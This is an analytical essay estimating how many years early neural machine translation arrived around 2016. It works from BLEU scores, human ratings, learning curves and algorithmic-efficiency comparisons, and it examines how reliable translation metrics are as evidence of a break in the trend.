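On average, the neural system scored 8.7 points higher for fluency (how natural the English was) but only 1 point higher for adequacy (how well it conveyed the meaning). At the 2 points a year that Graham and colleagues measured from 2007 to 2012, those leads equal about four years of progress in fluency and half a year in adequacy. These are rough estimates, because Graham and colleagues used different judges, test sentences and languages, and the online service was not always the best conventional system. But the lead was probably still much larger in fluency than in adequacy, since both scores came from the same comparison.

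The fluency figure does not measure the size of the break. Graham and colleagues had already warned against judging systems on fluency alone, since a translation can read well and have the wrong meaning. In one of Sennrich's examples, a German sentence describes a man attacked again by a *Schläger*, which can mean a thug or a racket. His neural system translated this grammatically but incorrectly as "attacked again by the racket".

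By WMT17, several neural designs were competing. Edinburgh's German-to-English system had improved at choosing between the senses of ambiguous words. Given a correct translation and versions with the wrong sense, the 2016 system ranked the correct one highest 83.5% of the time, and the best 2017 system did so 87.9% of the time. People choose correctly about 96% of the time when they see only a single sentence.

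### How many years early was the 2016 result?

WMT's test sets change every year, so Sennrich scored his group's English-to-German systems from several years on the 2013 set. The 2015 neural score is from Montreal, and the 2017 score is from Sennrich's later talk.

| System | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
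| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The neural score rose by 5.8 points between 2015 and 2016, but it ended only 2.7 points above the score conventional translation had already reached. The other 3.1 points closed the gap between them.

We can now work out how early the 2016 result was with the AI Impacts formula, which divides the gain by the past yearly rate and subtracts the time that passed. Phrase-based systems went from 20.3 in 2013 to 20.8 in 2015, a rate of 0.25 a year. The neural system's 24.7 is 3.9 points higher than the 2015 score:

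3.9 / 0.25 − 1 = 14.6 years early

That would be a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard of ten years. But syntax-based systems had overtaken phrase-based ones by 2015. The best conventional score went from 20.3 to 22.0, or 0.85 a year, and the neural system beat it by 2.7:

2.7 / 0.85 − 1 = 2.2 years early

The past rate could also come from the longer record. If conventional translation was still improving at the 1.3 BLEU a year of 2007 to 2014, the neural result was only about one year early:

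2.7 / 1.3 − 1 = 1.1 years early

The figure of 14.6 years is too high, and it is also fragile. It depends on a gain of half a point over two years, which is within the ordinary noise of BLEU scores. If the 2015 phrase-based system had scored 21.0 instead of 20.8, the neural system would have been 9.6 years early and would no longer count as a substantial jump. Counting only record phrase-based scores, which excludes the 20.8 because it was below the 2014 score, gives a past rate of 0.6 points a year and makes the neural system 4.3 years early.

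The best conventional score is the right baseline for judging whether machine translation improved faster than before. A comparison without syntax-based systems shows only how neural translation compares with phrase-based translation, the one older method that had nearly stopped improving. Sennrich's 2016 chart shows all three kinds of system, but his 2018 chart, from a talk whose subtitle is about breaking through a performance ceiling, omits the syntax-based ones. A reader who saw only the later chart would get the 15-year version of the story.

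The estimate of 2.2 years itself has a wide margin of error. Raising the 2013 score by half a point and lowering the 2015 score by the same amount would make the neural system 8 years early, while the opposite changes would make it 0.6 years early. The estimate also depends on whether 2016 is included, because the best conventional score rose by only 0.1 that year. Including it lowers the average gain of conventional systems since 2013 to 0.6 a year, and the neural system's lead of 2.6 over the best conventional system of the same year then equals 4.3 years of progress at that rate. However, researchers were already moving to neural translation by then, so conventional systems may have improved more slowly because fewer people were working on them.

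Almost all of these systems also come from one group. This matters little for conventional translation into German, because human judges at WMT16 ranked Edinburgh's syntax-based entry above every other conventional one. Montreal's 18.9 is harder to interpret because it looks low for a system that was competitive in 2015. A different comparison in Sennrich's 2018 talk also puts a Montreal system behind, by 22.0 to 24.4. A higher neural score for 2015 would change the calculation only if it were above 22.0, and would then make the 2016 step smaller.

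### Google's 2016 system

Google's results provide a check on Edinburgh's, using far more training data and Google's own human ratings. Le and Schuster (2016) announced Google's neural system that September in a blog post, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, claiming the "largest improvements to date for machine translation quality". Google immediately began using the system for all of Google Translate's Chinese-to-English translations, about 18 million a day.

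*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) compared Google's system with a phrase-based system from 2014 on the WMT 2014 English-to-German test set. The phrase-based system scored 20.7 BLEU, a single neural network 24.6, and an ensemble, which combines the predictions of eight networks, 26.3. At the two conventional rates of improvement given earlier, 0.85 and 1.3 BLEU a year, the single network arrived between 1.0 and 2.6 years early and the ensemble between 2.4 and 4.6. These results agree well with the Edinburgh figures, given that the test set and the developers were different.

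The change was more gradual for translation from English to French. The phrase-based system scored 37.0 and Google's ensemble 41.2, but other researchers had already published a neural ensemble that scored 40.4. Google's ensemble therefore raised the record by less than a point.

The human ratings look more impressive. Bilingual raters scored translations from 0 (complete nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They compared Google's old phrase-based product, its neural system and human translators on 500 sentences for each language pair.

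| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google described these results as a reduction in translation errors of roughly 60%, or of 55% to 85% in the blog post. These percentages are the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the neural system closed, not a count of errors. The neural system closed between 25% and 49% of the gap between the old system and a perfect score of 6. These figures are lower because human translators averaged only about 5. Wu and colleagues think that raters did not always fully understand the sentences,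 and note that the sentences were fairly simple and came without context.

The raw average gain was 0.44 on a scale of 6, or about 7 points on a scale of 100. At the pace Graham and colleagues found, that would be three or four years of progress. I don't put much weight on this conversion, because people use a short scale with written definitions differently from a 100-point one, but the result is in the same range as the other estimates.

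One of Google's experiments also shows that BLEU can rise slightly without an improvement in human ratings. The researchers gave their English-to-French networks extra training to raise BLEU directly. The ensemble's score rose from 40.4 to 41.2, about a year of progress at the conventional rate in the Edinburgh series, but its average human rating on 500 sentences went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Did progress also speed up afterwards?

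Even a small jump in 2016 would have mattered a great deal if translation then improved faster each year than it had before. The Edinburgh series is too short to show whether it did. Its neural systems gained 1.3 points from 2016 to 2017, compared with 0.85 a year for the best conventional systems, but the series has only two neural scores. Even three scores on each side of the switch to neural systems would reveal only a very large change in the yearly gain.

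The WMT 2014 English-to-German set has a longer record because researchers kept using it for years. The first two rows below are Google's figures, and the later scores come from NLP-progress' *Machine translation*, a public list of results. The last column excludes back-translation, in which a neural system translates ordinary German text into English to create extra sentence pairs for training.

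| Year | Best score to date | Best score to date without back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 20.7 (phrase-based) | 20.7 (phrase-based) |
| 2016 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 2017 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 2018 | 35.0 | 29.3 |
| 2019 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
| 2020 | 35.0 | 30.1 |

I have left out a score of 33.3 that the translation company DeepL gave in a press release, because it is unclear what kind of data its system used.

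The two columns support opposite answers. With back-translation included, the record rose by 4.4 points a year from 2016 to 2018, more than three times the fastest estimate of the earlier rate. Without it, the record rose by just under 1 point a year from 2016 to 2020, about the same as with conventional systems. If the starting point is Google's single network instead of its ensemble, the rise is 1.4 points a year, still close to the earlier rate.

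I think the column with back-translation is the fairer one. Conventional systems had always learned from untranslated text through their language models, and the phrase-based score of 20.7 comes from a paper about language models trained on a huge archive of web pages. A neural system without back-translation doesn't use untranslated text, so leaving the technique out makes neural progress look slower than it was.

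But the timing in that column is misleading. Edinburgh was using back-translation by 2016, and in one of Sennrich's comparisons it added 2.9 points to an English-to-German system. Google's 2016 system did not use it on this test. If it had, and had gained as much, the record would have been about 29 in 2016 and would have risen by 2.9 points a year to 2018. The jump in 2016 would then be larger than the column shows, and the rise after it slower. Either way, the best score in 2018 was 9 points above a trend of 1.3 BLEU a year from 2014, or about seven years ahead of it.

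This is the best evidence of a break in the translation record, but it does not show a lasting change in slope. Scores rose quickly for two years, then nobody on the list beat 35.0 for the next two. The test set was also four years old and public by 2018, so developers had had plenty of time to learn what worked on it.

A later report from Google makes the 2016 switch look less exceptional. In *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, Caswell and Liang (2020) announced an average gain of 5 BLEU across more than 100 languages from techniques Google had introduced over the previous year. They called this comparable to the gain from the switch to neural translation four years earlier, and human comparisons confirmed that the new models were better. The 50 languages with the least training data improved by an average of 7 points, which implies an average of only about 3 for the others.

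Caswell and Liang measured their 5-point gain against the neural models that Google had introduced in 2016. Spread over the four years since then, the gain is about 1.25 BLEU a year, close to the English-to-German rate from before neural translation, though the languages are too different for a strict comparison. Two gains of similar size in four years therefore don't show that progress had sped up. Much of what Google added in 2019 and 2020, including back-translation and a newer network design called the transformer, had also been in the research literature for two years or more. Researchers had already seen these gains arrive gradually, over many papers, by the time people who used Google Translate would have noticed a sudden improvement.

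## Why did neural translation overtake when it did?

Phrase-based systems work on a few words at a time. Their language models, for example, usually estimate the probability of each new word from the three before it. The context is this short because the models rely on counting how often each sequence occurs in their training text, and longer sequences soon become too rare to count. A vocabulary of 32,000 words allows about 10¹⁸ sequences of four words. *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the best Arabic-to-English systems of the time. Its language model was trained on 5 billion words, enough to cover only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

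Short context does most harm when two languages order their words differently. A German verb can come at the end of a clause, many words after the place where English needs it, and a four-word language model cannot score the whole rearranged clause at once. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) compared neural and phrase-based systems on all 30 directions between the six languages of the United Nations. The neural system matched or beat the phrase-based one in every direction except French to Spanish, and it led by 7 to 9 BLEU when one of the languages was Chinese. The large lead with Chinese fits the word-order explanation, although Chinese also differs from the other five languages in other ways.

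Building the parts separately was another weakness. The system of Devlin and colleagues combined a table of translation rules with a word-based language model, a second one based on grammatical structure, a model of sentence length and about 50,000 smaller features. A tuning program then chose a weight for each part:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

where each *f* is one part's rating of a candidate translation. Tuning could make the system rely less on a bad part, but it could not repair the part itself, as training can in a neural system.

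### Neural parts inside conventional systems

Neural networks first entered translation as extra terms in that sum. Devlin and colleagues added a small network that predicts each word of the translation from the three words before it and a window of 11 words in the source sentence. Sequences of 15 words repeat too rarely for counts to be useful, but a network can handle them because it represents each word as a list of numbers. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so what the network learns about one word carries over to similar words.

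The team varied the size of the window on a test of Arabic web-forum posts, starting from a fairly simple conventional system:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Conventional system alone | 33.8 |
| With network, no source words | 35.3 |
| With network, 3 source words | 37.8 |
| With network, 7 source words | 38.3 |
| With network, 11 source words | 38.4 |

The network without source words has no more context than a four-word language model, so its 1.5-point gain comes from using the same context better. The first three source words add 2.5 points and the other eight only 0.6. Short context was therefore only part of the problem. In this experiment, combining neighbouring words of both languages in one model mattered more.

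On NIST's reused Arabic documents, this network raised the simple system's score from 43.4 to 47.2, and several related networks brought it to 49.7. The team's full system, with features refined over several years, scored 49.8 before the new networks and 52.8 with all of them. The 52.8 extends the cleanest benchmark series from before neural translation, where the 2012 record was 49.5. That is a gain of 3.3 points in two years, or 1.65 a year, slightly less than the earlier rate of 1.9. With no neural part, the 2014 system scored 48.9, no better than the team's winning entry from 2012. Neural networks therefore seem to have supplied nearly all the progress on this test by then, yet the record stayed close to its old trend line.

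Earlier hybrids had gained less, between 0.2 and 1.7 BLEU in the team's survey. This was partly because networks were so slow that developers often used them only to re-rank a list of finished translations. Devlin and colleagues made theirs about 10,000 times faster, mainly by calculating much of it in advance, so they could use it while the system was still searching for a translation. On the web-forum test, re-ranking with the network added 0.3 BLEU to a system that already had a neural language model, while using it during the search added 1.6.

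Researchers kept building hybrid systems after neural translation had begun. *Beyond Word-based Language Model in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) again added neural language models to a phrase-based system as extra features. Where conventional systems already contained neural networks, comparing their scores with those of neural systems measures only the effect of moving to a fully neural design, and deep learning's total contribution is larger and more gradual than the step in 2016.

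### Attention, subwords and back-translation

The first fully neural systems had a bottleneck of their own. The encoder compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, which worked badly for long sentences, as Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, recounts. Attention, which researchers first described in September 2014, removed that bottleneck. The encoder now keeps a list *hᵢ* for each source word, and for each output word *t* the decoder uses a weighted average of them:

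cₜ = αₜ₁h₁ + αₜ₂h₂ + … + αₜₙhₙ

The weights add up to 1, and the network calculates new ones at every step. When it produces a verb, for example, it can put most of the weight on the source verb and some on the subject.

Long sentences remained a weakness for neural translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that a neural system with attention beat a phrase-based one on sentences of up to about 60 units (words or pieces of words) but did worse on longer ones. Above 80 units, its translations were about 14% too short.

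The second addition was splitting words into pieces. The decoder must give a probability to every item in its vocabulary at each step, so developers limited vocabularies to tens of thousands of items, which left out rarer words. The usual remedy, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, so that common words stay whole and rare words are split. Koehn and Knowles's system split the unfamiliar German word *choreographiertes* into "chore", "ograph" and "iertes" and correctly translated it as "choreographed", while the phrase-based system left it in German.

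Two German-to-English systems, one neural and one phrase-based, both scored 34.5 BLEU but differed on rare words. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of the words absent from its training data, and the phrase-based system 53.2%. But the neural system's errors could be harder to notice. For example, it translated *einkesselte*, which means "closed in on", as "stabbed".

Back-translation let neural systems train on untranslated text. In one comparison it added 2.9 points, as part of a larger gain. In *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) combined it with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training so that it memorises less, and with models that produce the translation both left to right and right to left. Together they added between 4.3 and 11.2 BLEU to the group's baseline systems, depending on the language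 pair.

Edinburgh's largest lead over the best conventional entry that year was 3.6 BLEU, less than the smallest of these gains, so without the additions its neural systems would probably have lost in all eight directions. Neural translation overtook conventional systems in 2016 because several improvements, most of them recent, had accumulated by then. The improvements continued the next year. *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that the group's new baselines beat its 2016 entries even before it added that year's other improvements.

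### Learning curves that cross

The systems in a competition differ in data, effort and design all at once, but Koehn and Knowles trained a neural and a phrase-based system on the same data. They took 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations and trained both systems on all of it, on half, on a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024.

| English words of training data | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural lead |
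|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | −14.8 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | +1.0 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | +2.7 |

Neural translation overtook statistical translation at about 15 million words of training data. With the least data, the neural system often produced fluent Spanish that was unrelated to the English. It translated a sentence about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination.

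Between the first two rows, the data doubles six times, and the neural system gains 4.0 BLEU points per doubling while the phrase-based system gains 1.4. Over the next four doublings, the neural gain falls to 1.35 points per doubling and the phrase-based gain to 0.9. The neural curve is therefore steeper throughout, but it flattens as the data grows. This fits Saphra and colleagues' claim that a new method can change the return on data. On a chart of BLEU against data, the switch to neural systems would appear as a change of slope where the two curves cross, with no jump.

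Untranslated text narrows the difference between phrase-based and neural systems. Koehn and Knowles's phrase-based system scored 30.4 with the full data when they added a language model trained on 2 billion extra words. That was only 0.7 behind a neural system that didn't use the extra words.

A shortage of translated text cannot explain why neural translation did not overtake until 2016, because developers already had enough text in 2013. The English–Spanish collection from that year's WMT competition, the last to include Spanish, was about 25 times larger than the crossing point. But developers did not yet have the attention mechanism.

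15 million words is not a fixed threshold either. Koehn and Knowles also trained German-to-English systems on specialised collections and tested each on text of the same kind. The neural system scored 42.1 against the phrase-based system's 39.8 when both were trained on 3 million words of computer manuals and software text, but 31.1 against 34.4 when they were trained on 18 million words of legal text.

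The threshold also moves as training methods improve. In 2017 Östling and Tiedemann, in *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages*, still found phrase-based translation the best option when data were scarce, and a standard neural system failed completely with 70,000 words and punctuation marks. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that such failures came from using settings designed for large collections. They trained German-to-English systems on transcripts of TED talks and changed the settings step by step:

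| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, settings like Koehn and Knowles's | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + general improvements to design and training | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + smaller subword vocabulary | 12.1 | – |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

With 100,000 words of training data, reducing the vocabulary from about 14,000 items to 2,000 added 4.9 points, because a network cannot learn much about an item that appears only a few times. The tuned neural system scored slightly higher than the phrase-based one at the smallest data size and much higher at every larger size. For Korean to English, the same tuning raised the neural score from 2.9 to 10.4, compared with 6.6 for the phrase-based system.

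Koehn and Knowles estimated that neural translation needed about 15 million words of training data to overtake statistical systems, though Sennrich and Zhang cite that result as more than 100 million. Even from the lower figure, the amount needed fell more than a hundredfold in two years. This ratio is rough because the languages and tests differ.

With 3.2 million words of training data, the final neural system led the phrase-based system by 6.2 BLEU, more than twice the lead that Edinburgh's neural system had on the 2013 German test set in 2016. A chart comparing the two methods at equal data would therefore show a large jump if it used 2019 systems. But developers had been improving neural systems since 2016, while the phrase-based system still used a standard toolkit, so the comparison shows how far neural translation had come by 2019 but is weak evidence of how suddenly it arrived.

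### How two straight lines can look like a jump

The same kind of crossing can happen over time. Suppose conventional systems score 20 + 0.5*t* in year *t* and neural systems score 10 + 3*t*. Neural systems start 10 points behind and close the gap by 2.5 points a year, so the lines cross at *t* = 10/2.5 = 4, where both score 22. The best available score rises by 0.5 a year before then and by 3 a year afterwards. It doesn't jump, because the two methods score the same when one replaces the other.

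| Year | Conventional | Neural | Best available | Best published, if neural teams wait until year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0 | 16 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 19 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 25 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 23.0 | 28 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 23.5 | 31 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

A yearly contest nevertheless records a gain of 3 points between years 4 and 5. By the AI Impacts formula, that result is 3/0.5 − 1 = 5 years early. If the contest took place every two years, the record would go from 22 in year 4 to 28 in year 6, which is 6/0.5 − 2 = 10 years early and counts as a substantial jump. With quarterly measurements, the first result after year 4 would be only 1.25 years early. The apparent jump just after the crossing is five times the interval between measurements, so in this model infrequent measurement causes all of it.

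Leaving out the new method's early results has a similar effect. A benchmark series lists only records, so it omits the neural scores of 10, 13, 16 and 19. Anyone tracking those scores separately could have predicted the crossing by year 3. The surprise is greater if the new method's results stay unpublished even after it has overtaken the old one. In the last column of the table, neural teams publish nothing until year 6, and the record then rises by 5.5 points in a year, which is again 10 years early. Companies can produce this pattern when they keep an old product in service until its replacement is clearly better.

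The model fits part of the Edinburgh record on the 2013 German test set. The best neural score rose from 18.9 in 2015 to 24.7 in 2016, while the best conventional score rose from 22.0 to 22.1. If both scores changed steadily between the two contests, they crossed about halfway through the year, without any jump. The earlier estimate that neural translation came 2.2 years early could then come from measuring only once a year. Actual progress was probably less steady, since a single technique such as back-translation could add several points at once, and the two neural scores came from different universities.

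The model fits less well after 2016. Edinburgh's neural score rose by only 1.3 points the next year, when a straight line would have added another 5.8. If neural systems in the model also slowed down after year 6, from 3 points a year to 0.5, the record would stay 5 points above the old trend line and run parallel to it. A long series would then show a jump equal to ten years of progress, although neither method had ever improved suddenly. Scores on the WMT 2014 set roughly followed the same pattern of fast catching-up and then a slowdown, climbing until 2018 and then levelling off.

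### The falling cost of a given score

Neural translation needed much more computing power than phrase-based translation, so when it overtook may have depended on when that power became affordable. Google's 2016 system trained on 96 graphics processors for six days, according to Popescu-Belis. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how quickly such computing requirements fell by counting the arithmetic operations that later methods needed to reach a fixed past level of performance.

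| Level to match | Later system | Reduction in computing | Time taken | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | EfficientNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| Seq2Seq, an early neural translator from 2014 | Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Google's 2016 translator | Transformer | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |

The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention throughout instead of recurrence, which reads a sentence one word after another. If hardware also improved at the Moore's law rate that Hernandez and Brown use, about 2.8-fold in three years, a laboratory with a constant budget could do the equivalent of about 170 times as much training in 2017 as in 2014. If training costs fell this fast, a new method's scores would rise steeply over time even if each doubling of effective computing added only a modest amount.

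These are only two comparisons, but they show that the computing power needed for training fell faster in translation than in image recognition. Because both start from neural systems, they cannot show whether the change from phrase-based to neural systems itself broke the trend at equal computing power. They also count only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

Not all of the transformer's gain came from its new structure. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the transformer, added the techniques introduced with newer designs to a recurrent system like Google's from 2016.

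| System | English to French, BLEU | English to German, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 recurrent system | 38.95 | 24.67 |
| Large transformer | 40.73 | 27.94 |
| Updated recurrent system | 41.00 | 28.49 |

The updated recurrent system slightly outperformed the transformer. The team then removed one technique at a time on the French task. The recurrent system lost 1.3 BLEU without synchronous training, in which all processors update the network together. Without label smoothing, which discourages the network from being too certain of one word, the recurrent system lost 0.7 and the transformer lost 0.2. Without multi-head attention, which calculates several weighted averages at once, the recurrent system lost 0.6 and the transformer lost 0.9. Neither system trained reliably without layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range.

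The recurrent system used multi-head attention, which came from the transformer, so it shared some of the transformer's structure as well as its training methods. Even so, the gap between Google's system and the transformer consisted of several improvements of about a point or less each. A yearly record would show them as one large step because they arrived together.

The comparison also depends on how we measure computing. The updated recurrent system needed about 10% fewer operations per sentence than the large transformer. But for French, it trained on 32 processors for five days, while the transformer used 16 for the same period, because the transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. The transformer therefore offers no gain over the updated recurrent system if we plot BLEU against operations, but it achieves almost the same score with half the processor time.

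### Gains that grow with scale

All these comparisons assume that a better method reduces the computing needed by a fixed factor, such as 9 or 61. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that factor depends on the size of the training run. They trained language models, which predict the next word, at a range of sizes, using both transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017.

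In both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of computing *C*. Say it falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*. The factor by which the new design reduces the computing needed for the same result is then

saving ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If *a* is two-thirds of *b*, the saving grows with the cube root of *C*, so a thousand times as much computing makes the saving ten times as large. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold saving at a low level of performance and a 29-fold saving at a higher one. They estimated a saving of about 77-fold for 2017 training runs, close to the 61-fold reduction in translation, and 352-fold for 2023 runs under the scaling practices common before 2022.

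The later figures are extrapolations from networks with at most 29 million adjustable connections, and they are sensitive to small errors in *a* and *b*. The researchers concede that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. Chen and colleagues give us reason to take that seriously, since their careful work on a recurrent translator closed the gap completely. But the tasks differ. A translator with attention can look back at the source sentence at every step, while a plain LSTM has to carry everything it has read in its memory. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits the transformer with only a sevenfold saving, but notes that tests on longer passages might show a larger one.

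The choice of baseline matters even more when an efficiency gain grows with computing. Computing for notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so Gundlach and colleagues' modern transformer appears to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, although its design never changes. It stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no yearly progress.

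On a chart of performance against computing power, a method like this produces a change of slope, just as neural translation does in Koehn and Knowles's chart against data. Whether performance jumps over time depends on how quickly developers scale up. The advantage appears gradually if they make their training runs a little larger each year. But if they test the method only on small runs, where it looks unimpressive, and then on one a thousand times larger, most of the gain appears in a single result.

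## How far can translation scores be trusted to show a break?

Most estimates of how early neural translation arrived rest on BLEU. For English to German, with the best conventional systems as the baseline, they range from about one year to four and a half years. Phrase-based systems build sentences from the kind of short word sequences that BLEU counts, while neural systems word sentences more freely. If neural systems' BLEU scores were too low for this reason, the real step in 2016 was larger than those estimates.

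Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production*, tested this at KantanMT, a company that sells custom translation systems. For translation from English into each of five languages, they trained a phrase-based system and a neural system on the same legal, medical and technical texts. They trained the neural systems for at most four days on one graphics processor, because longer runs would have delayed the company's projects. For each language, three translation students who were native speakers compared 200 pairs of translations in random order.

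| From English to | BLEU: phrase-based | BLEU: neural | Judges preferred phrase-based | Judges preferred neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 34% | 53% |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 58% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 19% | 56% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% |

The phrase-based systems scored higher on BLEU in all five languages, by 11 points on average, but the judges preferred the neural systems in every one. BLEU was also biased toward the phrase-based systems on single sentences. When all three judges preferred the neural translation, the phrase-based one had the higher BLEU score 48% of the time. The opposite mistake happened only 6% of the time.

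One of the team's examples suggests a cause. The English sentence mentions "the ministry responsible for the economy and scientific policy", but the German reference mentions the departments of the responsible minister. The phrase-based system produced the same ten German words as the reference, including the mention of departments, presumably because it had seen them together in training. It scored 58, while the neural system, which translated the English correctly but in different words, scored zero.

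Legal and technical documents are full of stock phrases like this, so the bias is probably much smaller for news. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared the best neural and phrase-based entries in nine translation directions at WMT16. The neural entry had the higher BLEU score in seven, and human judges preferred it in eight. BLEU and the judges differed only for Romanian to English, where the phrase-based entry scored 1.3 points higher but the judges preferred the neural one. If BLEU also undervalued neural translation into German by that much, Edinburgh's lead on the 2013 test set would have been 4.0 points instead of 2.7, and its 2016 system would have been 3.7 years early instead of 2.2.

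KantanMT's phrase-based systems were also at a disadvantage because their language models learned only from the translated side of the training pairs. Such systems normally use far more text. The students' preferences are good evidence that BLEU is biased, but they probably exaggerate the neural systems' lead over the best conventional systems of the time.

### The neural advantage on other measures

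Counting the corrections that people make to a translation avoids much of the problem, because it doesn't penalize a good translation for unusual wording. In a 2015 English-to-German comparison, reported in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016), the neural output needed 23% fewer edits than the phrase-based output, not counting moved words. The neural system did better despite having less data. Shterionov and colleagues point out that the phrase-based system had also learned from 2.4 billion words of extra text.

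Counting errors can show a larger improvement than BLEU scores do. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation*, Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017) had two annotators mark every error in three systems' Croatian translations of 100 English news sentences. The neural system's output had 54% fewer words with errors than the phrase-based system's, but its BLEU score was only 21% higher.

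That looks like more evidence that BLEU undervalues neural translation, but the third system suggests otherwise. It was a "factored" phrase-based system, which also predicts the grammatical form of each Croatian word. This gives us a conventional improvement to compare with the neural one:

| Step | BLEU gain | Fall in words with errors | Fall per BLEU point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based to factored | 1.6 | 20% | 13% |
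| Factored to neural | 3.9 | 42% | 13% |

Each BLEU point gained came with the same proportional fall in errors in both steps, so BLEU did not understate the neural system's improvement on this test. The match may be partly due to chance, since the BLEU scores cover 1,000 sentences and the error counts only 100, and the annotators agreed only moderately about where the errors were. But it shows that "54% fewer errors" and "21% higher BLEU" can describe the same improvement on different scales.

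The 54% reduction also depends on the baseline. The reduction is 42% against the factored system, the better of the two conventional ones. Most of that improvement is in fluency. The number of words with accuracy errors fell only from 291 to 266, which could easily be chance, while the number with fluency errors fell from 518 to about 200. (The published table gives 188, but its totals imply 203.) The neural system left out more of the source than either of the others, with 49 words marked for omissions compared with 23 for the factored system.

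Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena measured fluency automatically in their nine translation directions using perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the next word. Lower perplexity means more natural text. The neural translations had about 10% lower perplexity on average. For Russian to English it was 14% lower, even though the neural system's BLEU score was 1.1 points worse. The language model was itself a neural network, so its scores might have been biased toward neural output, but WMT's human judges had also found the neural translations into English more fluent.

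The neural advantage was 10%, 23% or 54%, depending on the measure. We can't convert any of these figures into years of progress, because none of the studies includes a series of earlier results on the same measure.

### Scores from different papers

Differences in how researchers calculate BLEU can distort the trend in either direction, unlike BLEU's bias, whose direction is known. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the same translations from one online system at WMT17 using three common ways of splitting text into words. The highest and lowest scores differed by about 1.0 point on average over 12 translation directions, and by 1.8 for German to English. Compared with a common tool for splitting text, WMT's official method raised the English-to-German score from 25.8 to 26.6 and lowered the English-to-Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0.

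Such differences matter because researchers increasingly copy scores from earlier papers. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Before 2015, almost none copied scores, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. In those two years, 82% of papers judged translation quality by BLEU alone. To show what can go wrong, Marie and colleagues rescored two WMT20 systems after applying common text processing, and trained their own systems on slightly different data.

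The table below compares some of these effects with the two earlier estimates of conventional progress in English-to-German translation, 0.85 and 1.3 BLEU a year. Those rates are only a rough guide for the other languages.

| What differs | BLEU points | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into words, average of 12 directions | 1.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Splitting text into words, German to English | 1.8 | 1.4–2.1 |
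| Splitting text and standardising punctuation, Chinese to English | 2.9 | 2.2–3.4 |
| Two reference translations instead of one, English to Finnish | 3.2 | 2.5–3.8 |
| Leaving out training sentences over 60 word pieces instead of 120, English to German | 4.3 | 3.3–5.1 |

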